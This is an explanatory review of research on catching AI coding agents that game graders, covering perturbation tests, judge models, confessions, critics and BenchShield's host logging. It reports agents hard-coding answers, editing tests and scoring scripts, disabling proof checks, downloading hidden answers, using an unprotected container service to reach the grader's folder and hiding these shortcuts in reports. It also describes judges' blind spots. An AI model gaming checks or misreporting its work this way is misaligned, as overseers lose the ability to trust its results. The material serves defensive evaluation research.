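Wang and colleagues tested arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning. None of the studies discussed here tested self-consistency directly on agents' shortcuts, so the percentages in the table are calculations, not measured detection rates.

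### Changing the task without changing its meaning

A stronger check changes something that shouldn't matter and tests whether the solution still works. Suppose each test in the shipping project passes the function an order with a number, a list of items and a destination. The agent has added a line that returns 7.00 whenever the order number is 1001. The harness changes the number to 5001 and nothing else. A correct function still returns 7.00, but the hard-coded one runs the faulty calculation because the order number no longer matches.

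The charge should stay the same, so nobody has to work out a new expected answer. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They check a known relation between two outputs instead of checking each output against an answer key.

Each change exposes only shortcuts that rely on the thing it alters. If the agent's line checks for the parcel's weight and destination, changing the order number won't expose it. The tester then needs orders with other weights, and either the correct charge for each or a weaker relation to check, such as that a heavier parcel never costs less to send. The tester also has to be sure that the change shouldn't affect the correct charge. If the shop gives free delivery to its first hundred orders, changing an order number can make code without a shortcut return a different amount.

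*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A grader that only compares labels accepts the list.

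Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same output on the original puzzle and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its color and other attributes. Because a genuine rule passes both checks, the researchers count any output that passes only the first, such as a list of names, as a shortcut. The test needs only one output and no access to the model's reasoning. It also detects lists disguised as general rules, such as one from GPT-5 whose conditions amounted to having one of several named cars.

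Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, an open model, took this shortcut, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The harder half of the 20 difficulty levels accounted for 458 of the 498 shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning settings, with none at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's answers during training. Comparing the model families can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained two copies of the same base model, varying only the grader. With the grader that compared labels on the original puzzle, a gap between the original and renamed scores appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the grader that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed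 near zero.

The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle. Because the renaming leaves the attributes unchanged, a model that described each eastbound train in full, instead of naming it, could still pass both checks without finding a general rule.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model can catch shortcuts that the first one misses, but how many it catches depends on how much their errors overlap. If two models each miss 30% of shortcuts and their misses are independent, only 9% of shortcuts get past both. If they miss the same shortcuts, 30% still get past both.

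*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

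After adjustment for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, so choosing another company's model adds only a little independence. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

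Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. A fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An earlier measure, on which Goel and colleagues build, is

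κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed share of such matches and c_exp the share expected by chance. If these two models matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The version that Goel and colleagues use also takes account of which wrong answer each model favors and how strongly.

They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The small model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41% against the Llama model's 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge will accept a wrong answer if it holds the same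 wrong belief as the model it grades.

These are errors on exam questions, and the overlap in shortcuts could be larger or smaller. Recognizing a shortcut is also a different task from resisting one. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 found most of the hard-coded answers, although it had written half of the submissions. Anyone who relies on several models to catch what one misses should still measure the overlap on labeled shortcuts instead of assuming independence.

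### Models reviewing their own work

A model may miss a fault in its own work that it could spot elsewhere. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept a code change or other action fixed and varied only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

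When the model rated repairs to real software in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance that a working repair receives a higher rating than a failing one) of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a repair from its previous reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. The ratings of failing code rose most, which is the most harmful kind of error if the rating decides whether the code is used.

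The researchers also planted comments in the code that told the agent to write something insecure, a form of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code written according to such instructions. In tests of office tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were one-fifth to one-tenth as common.

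The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation and on whether the model had really produced it. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Because the bias was weaker for actions by people or other models, a developer who tests a reviewer on stored examples may overestimate how well it will review its own work.

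Reviewing the work in a new conversation is an easy precaution because it needs no second model, but it doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's knowledge rather than its role in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues measured judgments of correctness and risk, but a hard-coded solution can look both correct and harmless.

### Asking a model what it did

Agents' unprompted accounts of their work leave out too much to save a reviewer much reading, even though an agent can report which commands it ran. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared models' answers about shortcuts with their behavior. They first gave seven models written dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases.

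Five of the models then worked as agents on 20 short programming tasks modeled on *ImpossibleBench*, each with one test that contradicted the specification. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or its solution passed the contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had chosen no shortcuts in the dilemmas, cheated in 86% of runs. Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

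These three models clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of cases, although they recognized it in their reasoning in 95%. A reviewer who could read the reasoning would therefore learn much more than a user who read the closing report. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing.

The instructions had told the agent to follow the specification but also said that acceptance required every test to pass. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of 280 further runs across seven models involved cheating. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have been a response to conflicting instructions. That makes the missing disclosure more important, because the developer was the person who could have resolved the conflict.

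Other experiments support the same conclusion. Prasad and colleagues found that in 42.7% of the 681 *BaitBench* runs that both judges labeled as hacking, the agent named the shortcut but presented it as a success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers runs in which agents reached an answer without doing the work. The usual evidence was a correct value that appeared in no program output and in nothing the agent had read, while explicit admissions were the rarest.

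OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report more honestly on their own answers. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation does not lower that reward.

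In one example, a user wanted a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count the words reliably and instead wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that trusted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, calculating the confessions' recall also requires the rate of violations. The confessions would miss about 9% of violations if half of the responses contained one, and 44% if a tenth did.

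OpenAI also used a weak grader, which the model could fool, to reward both the answers and the confessions. The answers' scores from the weak grader rose, while their scores from a stronger grader fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they included nearly all the model's violations. OpenAI suggests that an honest account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

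Most of the missed violations came from confusion, for example when the model did not realize that it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for detecting unintended shortcuts, because an agent that believes deleting the shipping tests was the right response to "get rid of the failing tests" would not know to report it. Confessions also report a shortcut only after the agent has taken it. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

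Keeping the confession separate from the answer's reward also avoids the false alarms that Jiang and colleagues encountered when they based a training penalty on self-reports. Even when the penalty was milder than in the runs described earlier, it took an average of 0.6 points from honest passing solutions.

### Correcting the instructions

Sometimes the instructions are at fault, and a model's attempt to exploit them can show where. In *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025), the model writes a response under the original instructions and explains why that response is good by their standards. It then rewrites the instructions with the response and explanation in view, and does the task again under the new version.

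Gallego tested the method with planted loopholes. In the writing tasks, the loophole was a passage, disguised as grading code, that gave a perfect score to any text containing a particular irrelevant word. Across five models, 59% of the first responses included the word. After the method was applied to the instructions, 3.2% did. Telling the models not to exploit the grading was less effective, with an average rate of about 42%. A separate judge assessed the texts against the original, sound instructions and found that their quality had held steady or improved.

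In the coding tasks, the project's instruction file contained a note that the agent should always end its texts with a question, supposedly to increase user engagement. Codex with o3 followed the note in 63% of its first attempts and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 in 75%. Neither followed it after the revision, but each was tested on only eight tasks.

The planted passages were conspicuous and unrelated to the task, which probably made them easy to remove. Real flaws and real requirements may be harder to tell apart. For example, some developers would want an agent to obey a note in their instruction file about ending with a question. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its instructions also has a new way to take shortcuts, because it could drop a requirement that it finds hard to meet. A harness could reduce this risk by showing the developer the revised instructions before the second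 attempt. In the shipping project, the developer would only need to read one changed sentence, such as "correct the charging function so that the failing tests pass".

### Reminders, completion gates and separate critics

Developers have to decide when the harness should request a check and who should carry it out. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs on seven coding models. Two designs added advice on checking to the initial instructions, and three sent reminders during the work. Eight used completion gates, which stop the agent when it tries to finish and prompt it to check or continue. In the other four, a separate model, the critic, reviewed the work and returned its findings to the agent.

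The critic started in a fresh context with the task description and the agent's changes. In two of the designs, it also received the record of the run. It could run its own checks in the agent's sandbox but had no permission to change the work. Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model, was the critic throughout.

The researchers used selected tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The table gives the range of average gains across the designs of each type, in percentage points of tasks solved. It also gives the cost relative to a run without the added check.

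| Type of check | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders during work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Completion gates | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.76 where the gate rejects the work |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

Reminders could help because agents rarely checked their edits. Without reminders, agents followed only 6–14% of their file-changing steps with a recognizable check before making another change or finishing. Completion gates made agents do more work, but an agent sent back to check its own solution often kept the assumption that had caused the error.

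A critic could break that assumption. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log lines, tested it and said it was done. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed.

Separate review differs from self-checking in several ways, including the model, the fresh context and the additional tests, so comparing the two can't show which difference produced the gain. A critic from the agent's own model family did help Qwen3.7-Max, which gained 11 to 19 points on Terminal-Bench with Qwen3.7-Plus as its critic. Results varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points from the four review designs, while GLM-5.2 ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7.

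Giving the critic the full record of the run did not help consistently. It produced the largest gain on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench a critic that saw only the task and the changes did best. Reading the record also raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. More review raised average success on Terminal-Bench modestly, from 62.7% with one review to 66.1% with four successive rounds and 65.8% with four separate critics. All four critics used the same model, so they may have missed the same problems, which would have limited the gain.

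These figures all measure task success, not detection of shortcuts. The researchers counted how often the final work passed the grader, but did not label runs that passed by taking an unintended shortcut, so a run that fooled the grader would count as a success. A critic that exposed hard-coded answers would score the same as one that found an ordinary programming error. A critic that reads only the changed files is also unlikely to notice that an agent logged in to a live database.

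Checking can cause damage. In one run, an agent with extra instructions to test its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. It rebuilt the repository, but an essential component was missing and the agent failed the task. The same model had passed without the extra instructions.

### Deciding whether to release a result

A harness can also decide whether to accept the agent's claim that it has finished, without intervening in the agent's work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested such a check on simulated customer service for an online retailer. A hidden grader determined whether each run reached the right outcome. The researchers called a run a false pass if the agent ended it as complete and the check accepted it, but the outcome was wrong.

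After the run, the same model that had served the customer checked the result. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could reject the result as incomplete. It could not look at the order database.

Across 229 runs, the check rejected 83 of the 137 with the wrong outcome (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%). These rejections reduced false passes from 57.2% to 21.0% of all runs. The check cost less than one cent per run. In a small test on airline bookings, it again rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

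These false passes include honest mistakes as well as shortcuts, so 61% is not the recall for shortcuts alone. The check's 84% precision would fall to about 15% at a base rate of 5%.

To compare designs, the researchers calculated

net value = VΔP + LΔF − ΔC,

where ΔP is the increase in the share of correct outcomes, ΔF the reduction in the share of false passes and ΔC the added cost. V is the value of a correct outcome and L the loss from a false pass. When a false pass is expensive, the check adds more value than better planning does. In matched comparisons, it also avoided nearly as many false passes as a full set of controls, at a twelfth of the added cost.

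The formula overstates the check's benefit because it counts a correct outcome at full value even when the check has rejected it. In the retail runs, the check stopped 83 false passes and withheld 16 correct results. If a withheld result loses all its value, and the small running cost is ignored, the check is worthwhile only when the harm from a false pass is more than 16/83, or about a fifth, of the value of a correct result. The threshold would be higher for agents that fail less often.

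The rejection also comes after the agent has acted. If the agent has refunded the wrong order, the harness can withhold the message that the job is done, but the refund has already gone through.

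## Recorded agent runs: what transcripts reveal and what system logs add

The customer-service check covered only the end of each conversation, but a harness can keep the whole transcript and evidence from the host machine. Several groups have searched such records for shortcuts, either to measure how well a judge finds known ones or to learn how often agents take them.

### Finding one command among hundreds

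Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested judges on HackBench, a set of 169 recorded runs that all contain a shortcut. The agents worked on machine-learning research tasks, such as training the most accurate classifier possible, and acted only by typing commands. The median run has 264 commands and over a million characters of text. Typically only one command is the shortcut, and the judge has to identify it by number.

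Many of these commands look ordinary out of context. In one example, an agent adds the held-out test data to its training data, and in another, it edits the grader to keep its best result instead of the average. Agents copy files and edit scripts throughout a research project, so the judge has to understand the scoring to recognize which copy or edit makes the score invalid.

Only 41 of the runs contain shortcuts that agents took on their own. In early trials, agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and they used only a few types of shortcuts. For the other 128 runs, the researchers had GLM-5.2 insert shortcut commands into an honest transcript and alter any later output that those commands would have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked each edited transcript, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

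The researchers scored each run separately and averaged the scores. If the shortcut is a single command and the judge flags both that command and a legitimate one, the judge's recall for the run is 100% and its precision is 50%.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
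| Kimi K3 | 54% | 57% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

The best of these judges could help a reviewer find the right place in a long transcript, although it would still miss more than a quarter of the shortcut commands in an average run. HackBench includes no clean runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms on honest work. In ordinary use, every command that a judge flags in a clean run is a false alarm, so precision would be lower than in the table.

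The way the researchers built the collection may also have affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates for the 41 natural shortcuts, so the collection omits any it missed, which could inflate its measured recall. The inserted shortcuts may be unusually hard to find, since the original agent did not take them and had no reason to mention them later.

### Comparing transcripts with each other

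*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a collection of 517 transcripts, of which 249 are clean and the rest cover 54 kinds of shortcut. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the transcripts as synthetic conversations between a user and a coding agent, with simulated tool use. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81% of them. The average conversation has 26 messages, so it is much shorter than a HackBench run.

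The judges read either one transcript at a time or a group of five or ten. The researchers measured performance with macro F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for finding shortcuts and the F1 for recognizing clean runs. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, with 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it could compare several.

These figures are scores for judging runs, not the share of shortcuts that GPT-5.2 caught. A score of 45% is poor, because random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of runs. A judge can score that low by flagging almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made no false accusations on single transcripts but caught very few of the shortcuts. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten transcripts at once.

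Comparison probably helps because clean runs show the judge what ordinary work looks like. Judges identified the type of shortcut more accurately when 90% of a group was clean than when 25% was, which is encouraging for ordinary use. But the researchers stopped at ten transcripts because several of the models could read only 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and a single HackBench transcript might exceed that limit.

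The researchers read 34 transcripts per judge to find out why the judges failed. The judges often cleared an agent because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also tended to treat a sham solution as merely poor engineering. Relying on the user's acceptance is a serious weakness, because a user who overlooks a shortcut will accept the work.

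Judges were much better at recognizing tampering with tests than at recognizing leaked information or misused tools. Three of the best judges gave the same verdict on 90.9% of transcripts, so if they were used as a panel, they would probably miss many of the same shortcuts.

### Removing the agent's reasoning

The *BaitBench* transcripts showed that agents often name a shortcut in their reasoning, so a judge may rely on what the agent wrote as well as what it did. Terminal Wrench makes it possible to separate these two kinds of evidence. It is a collection of 3,632 runs in which agents, instructed to look for exploits, exploited the grader of a command-line task.

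In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), model judges with a false-positive rate of 5% caught 62% of the shortcuts in this collection when they could read the agents' messages. They caught 44% when the messages were blank and only the commands and their output remained. If 5% of runs contained shortcuts, removing the messages would reduce precision from about 39% to 32%.

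The collection's headline figure of 82% comes from transcripts that still included the prompt telling the agent to cheat. Even the 62% figure may be too high. A model had rewritten the agents' messages to remove references to cheating, but Belenky and colleagues flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts because they still seemed to mention the agent's assignment. Their filter erred on the side of flagging too many transcripts.

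Belenky and colleagues removed those transcripts and trained a small detector on the rest. They roughly estimate that it costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run as a large judge. It caught 83% of the shortcuts in its test set at the same false-positive rate, but only 9% when they deleted the reasoning from its input. A version trained without reasoning from the start caught 23%. Most of the shortcuts it missed consisted of listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents do all the time.

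A judge that relies on the agent's words will therefore do worse when the harness doesn't record them, or when the agent has stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Qwen3-8B, for example, stopped commenting on its shortcuts when Jiang and colleagues penalized it during training.

### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Even a complete transcript leaves out much of what happens between the agent's last command and its score, and may not show which files reached the grader or where the harness read the result. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) extended a benchmark harness so that the host machine records these steps. They divide a run into set-up, the agent's work, handover of the results, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs and feedback. The score is trustworthy only if seven conditions hold.

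| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see material reserved for the grader | The agent reads the hidden tests |
| Authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the scoring script |
| Handover | Only the declared results pass from the agent to the grader | A stray settings file changes how the tests run |
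| Origin of the score | The score comes from the grader's own output | The harness reads the score from a file that the agent can edit |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass | The agent crashes the tests and receives full marks |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected | One run's answers are still on the disk during the next run |
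| Meaning | A passing result shows what the benchmark is supposed to measure | Hard-coded shipping charges pass a test suite that checks only three orders |

The host's records can provide evidence on every condition except meaning, which requires a judgment about the task's purpose. A single shortcut can violate several conditions in turn. For example, in the runs that Zheng and colleagues labeled, agents that gained control of something the grader relied on often then supplied the score themselves or triggered a failure that counted as a pass.

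Zheng and colleagues wrote the other six conditions as rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check every state the description allows. The program tests whether safe configurations ever break a rule, whether unsafe ones do, and whether an honest agent can still finish. These checks apply only to the model of the harness, so a bug could still make a real harness break a rule.

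### Checking the task before the run

Before any agent starts, BenchShield examines the task's files and the harness settings. It maps the files and programs, linking them by the operations, such as reading or copying, that one can perform on another. It then uses a method that security researchers call taint analysis. It marks four kinds of influence: control by the agent, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. It traces the marks along the links and reports any path that brings a mark to a place where it would violate a condition.

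Suppose a benchmark uses the shipping project as a task, and its set-up script mistakenly copies the hidden tests into the agent's folder. The mark for protected information follows the copy to the agent and triggers a warning. The warning identifies a flaw in the task, since no agent has run yet.

Fixed rules can't interpret some parts of a task, such as whether a set-up file contains an answer. Language models read these parts and can add marks and links to the map, but not remove any. A model's mistake can therefore cause a false warning but can't hide a path that the fixed rules found.

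Zheng and colleagues compared this check with BenchJack, an existing scanner for benchmark flaws, on three benchmarks in which people had already traced agents' shortcuts. Over five attempts per task, BenchShield recovered the complete chain of violated conditions for 77–100% of the shortcuts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23–94% for BenchJack. BenchShield was less successful at identifying the exact channel the agent had used (43–78%, compared with 16–56% for BenchJack).

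The comparison measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many of the reported paths were false alarms. Zheng and colleagues also had to translate BenchJack's findings into their own conditions, which may have put BenchJack at a disadvantage.

### Two shortcuts that an isolated grader accepted

The check on the task shows what an agent could do, but not what a particular agent did. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with two runs from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. In both, the agent received full marks for a shortcut even though the grader ran in a separate environment that the agent could not change.

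One task required changes to a project in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every mathematical proof. The agent submitted a "proof" that the kernel would have rejected, along with a setting that turned off the kernel's check. As its procedure required, the grader added the submission to a fresh copy of the project and rebuilt everything, but the rebuilt project no longer checked proofs.

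Isolation had stopped the agent from editing the grader, but the submission changed how the grader worked. Rejecting any submission that mentions this setting would block only this trick. Zheng and colleagues argue for a general boundary that specifies what may pass from the agent to the grader, so that nothing the agent writes can determine how strictly the grader checks the submission.

In the other task, the agent had to identify which of a telecoms company's messy billing records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its file passed all ten tests. In another run of the same task, an agent worked out the groups from the billing records and received the same score.

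The evidence that distinguishes these two runs is in the agent's network use. Better tests of the final file would not have separated them, because a correct answer doesn't show how the agent obtained it. A person or a model still has to recognize that the downloaded file contained the answers and not, for example, ordinary documentation.

### What the host's records add

During a run, BenchShield records the agent's file and network operations, the files that reach the grader and the source of the score. Fixed rules compare these events with the conditions. Where an event needs interpretation, separate instances of a model each examine the evidence for one question, and none of them can alter the recorded events. The run then receives one of four verdicts:

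- The run satisfied the checks.
- The task offered a shortcut, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- The agent used or attempted a shortcut.
- The evidence is inconclusive.

Some of this evidence still comes from the agent's side of the system. The agent's commands run inside a container, a sealed-off environment, and the host's recorder cannot record activity inside it, so BenchShield reconstructs file and network operations from the agent's tool calls. This method can miss network traffic that a program creates directly. The evidence about the grader's input and the source of the score is more independent, because the agent has no part in recording either.

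Some shortcuts leave no suspicious event. In one task, the agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. When the grader ran it, the program rewrote the robot's description to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent had only written the file the task asked for. A model found the shortcut by reading that file and its edit history, including one edit that repaired the tampering code without changing the movements.

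Another agent exploited a weakness in the harness. It lacked permission to write to the folder that the grader would read, but it found that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password. It used that service to put a file in the folder. The grader rejected the file, and the run scored zero. Checking the task's files could not have revealed this route, because the service was part of the harness and appeared in none of them. Every benchmark that used the same sandbox configuration had the same weakness.

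Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield's verdicts on 144 runs.

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no shortcut available | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, shortcut available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield gave a conclusive verdict on 126 runs (87.5%), and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. Its recall was 83% if inconclusive results on runs with shortcuts count as misses. It wrongly reported that the agent had taken a shortcut in 3 of the 84 honest runs, a false-positive rate of just under 4%. It never classified a run with a shortcut as satisfying the checks, though for two such runs it reported only that a shortcut had been available.

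The test was easier than ordinary use. The runs with shortcuts were replays of earlier recordings, and the runs with no shortcut available used the benchmark's reference solutions. In the remaining honest runs, a live agent received guidance based on those solutions. An unguided agent would probably explore more and make more mistakes, which could cause more false alarms.

The fixed rules produced verdicts in less than two minutes per run and required no model. With the models' interpretation included, the cost was $5 to $10 per run.

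For comparison, Zheng and colleagues gave a judge only the task, the transcript and the result. The judge classified 36% of the runs correctly, missing 65% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper describes a sample of 40 runs, but these error rates are more consistent with 40 shortcut runs and 40 honest ones. Because the sample was separate from the 144 runs above and the judge could give only two verdicts, the gap between 96% and 36% does not measure how much the host's records add.

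### Why judges did well in one study and badly in another

In *EvilGenie*, a judge that saw only the problem and the final solution caught most of the shortcuts with very few false alarms. The judge in the *BenchShield* comparison saw the entire transcript but did worse than chance.

Task length probably explains some of the difference, since judges in *ImpossibleBench* also did worse on large repositories than on short problems. But length alone should not push a judge below chance. Claude Opus 5, which Zheng and colleagues used throughout their evaluation, found most of the shortcut commands in HackBench's very long transcripts.

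The evidence also differed. The *EvilGenie* judge read the file that contained the shortcut, whereas many of the shortcuts in the *BenchShield* runs depended on facts outside the transcript, such as whether the grader used a file the agent had changed. A judge without those facts may flag a harmless edit and overlook one that determined the score.

How the labels were made may matter most. Gabor and colleagues labeled the *EvilGenie* submissions by reading code that the judge had also read. Zheng and colleagues' annotators also consulted the grader's code, its output and the task's configuration, so a judge could reach a reasonable conclusion from the transcript and still contradict the label.

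The annotators also had to decide borderline cases, such as an agent that tried an exploit, gave up and then solved the task honestly. A judge that applied a different rule to these cases would often disagree with the annotators.

Neither study had the same judge assess the same runs both with and without the host's records. That comparison would show how much of the difference comes from the records.

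### Isolating the grader

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many shortcuts a harness could prevent without detecting anything. Of the 456 human-labeled runs they used, 314 (69%) contained a shortcut. This is not the rate among the more than 31,000 public runs that supplied most of their material, because they selected runs for close study and the collection includes shortcuts that researchers had deliberately provoked.

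The shortcut rate in the labeled collection depends heavily on how runs were selected. Two of the three benchmarks supplied 31,482 runs, but only 73 of those entered the collection, and 62 of the 73 (85%) contained a shortcut. If all the other runs were clean, the rate across all 31,482 would be about 0.2%. Nobody labeled the others, so the true rate could be much higher.

Agents in the labeled runs usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at a shortcut came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%. A check that covers only the beginning of a run would miss most shortcuts.

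For each shortcut, the researchers worked out whether each isolation measure on its own would have made it impossible. They did not rerun the agents.

| Measure | Estimated effect on tasks that offered a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | Removes 82–95% of violations of observation, authority, handover and origin of the score |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Achieves most of the same effect for observation |
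| Running the agent without administrator rights | Removes about half of the violations of observation and authority |
| Making the task's files read-only | Removes about a third of the violations of authority |
| Restricting the agent's requests to the operating system | Removes about 2% |
| Blocking network access | Removes about 2% |

Running the grader in a separate environment is the most effective measure, and it requires no model. Thaman's experiment with removing opportunities for exploits supports this.

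None of the six measures affected failure handling or meaning. A grader that counts a crash as a pass will do so in any environment. In the shipping project, a test suite that checks only three orders will accept hard-coded amounts even if the agent never sees or touches the tests. Someone has to correct the grader itself, for example by adding orders or counting every crash as a failure.

The estimates also depend on the tasks in the collection. Blocking network access had little effect because most of the recorded shortcuts used files already on the machine. But the agent with the telecoms records needed a network connection to download the answers. For benchmarks whose answers are public, finding them online can be the main shortcut.

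### Auditing whole benchmarks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in all 1,300 runs of a benchmark with 20 very large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat service Slack. A judge read each run's transcript and the grader's output, and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had taken at least one step toward a shortcut, such as probing the grader. If the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to get around the grader, the run scored 0.85 or more.

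By these thresholds, agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%, or 132 runs. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The harness may also matter. In a smaller analysis of failed runs, shortcuts accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, and 24% of those in Codex. The Terminus figure comes from only 42 failures.

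None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned a reward. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had an agent search each task for ways to cheat and fixed the weaknesses it found. During the runs, the harness restricted network access on some tasks and used hidden tests and checks for cheating. This suggests that careful preparation can defeat many shortcuts even when agents keep trying them.

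The audit may have missed shortcuts that succeeded. It relied on traces in the transcript and alarms from the grader, and a shortcut that fooled the grader would not have set off an alarm. Desai and colleagues did not measure how many shortcuts the judge missed, and they describe their rates as lower bounds.

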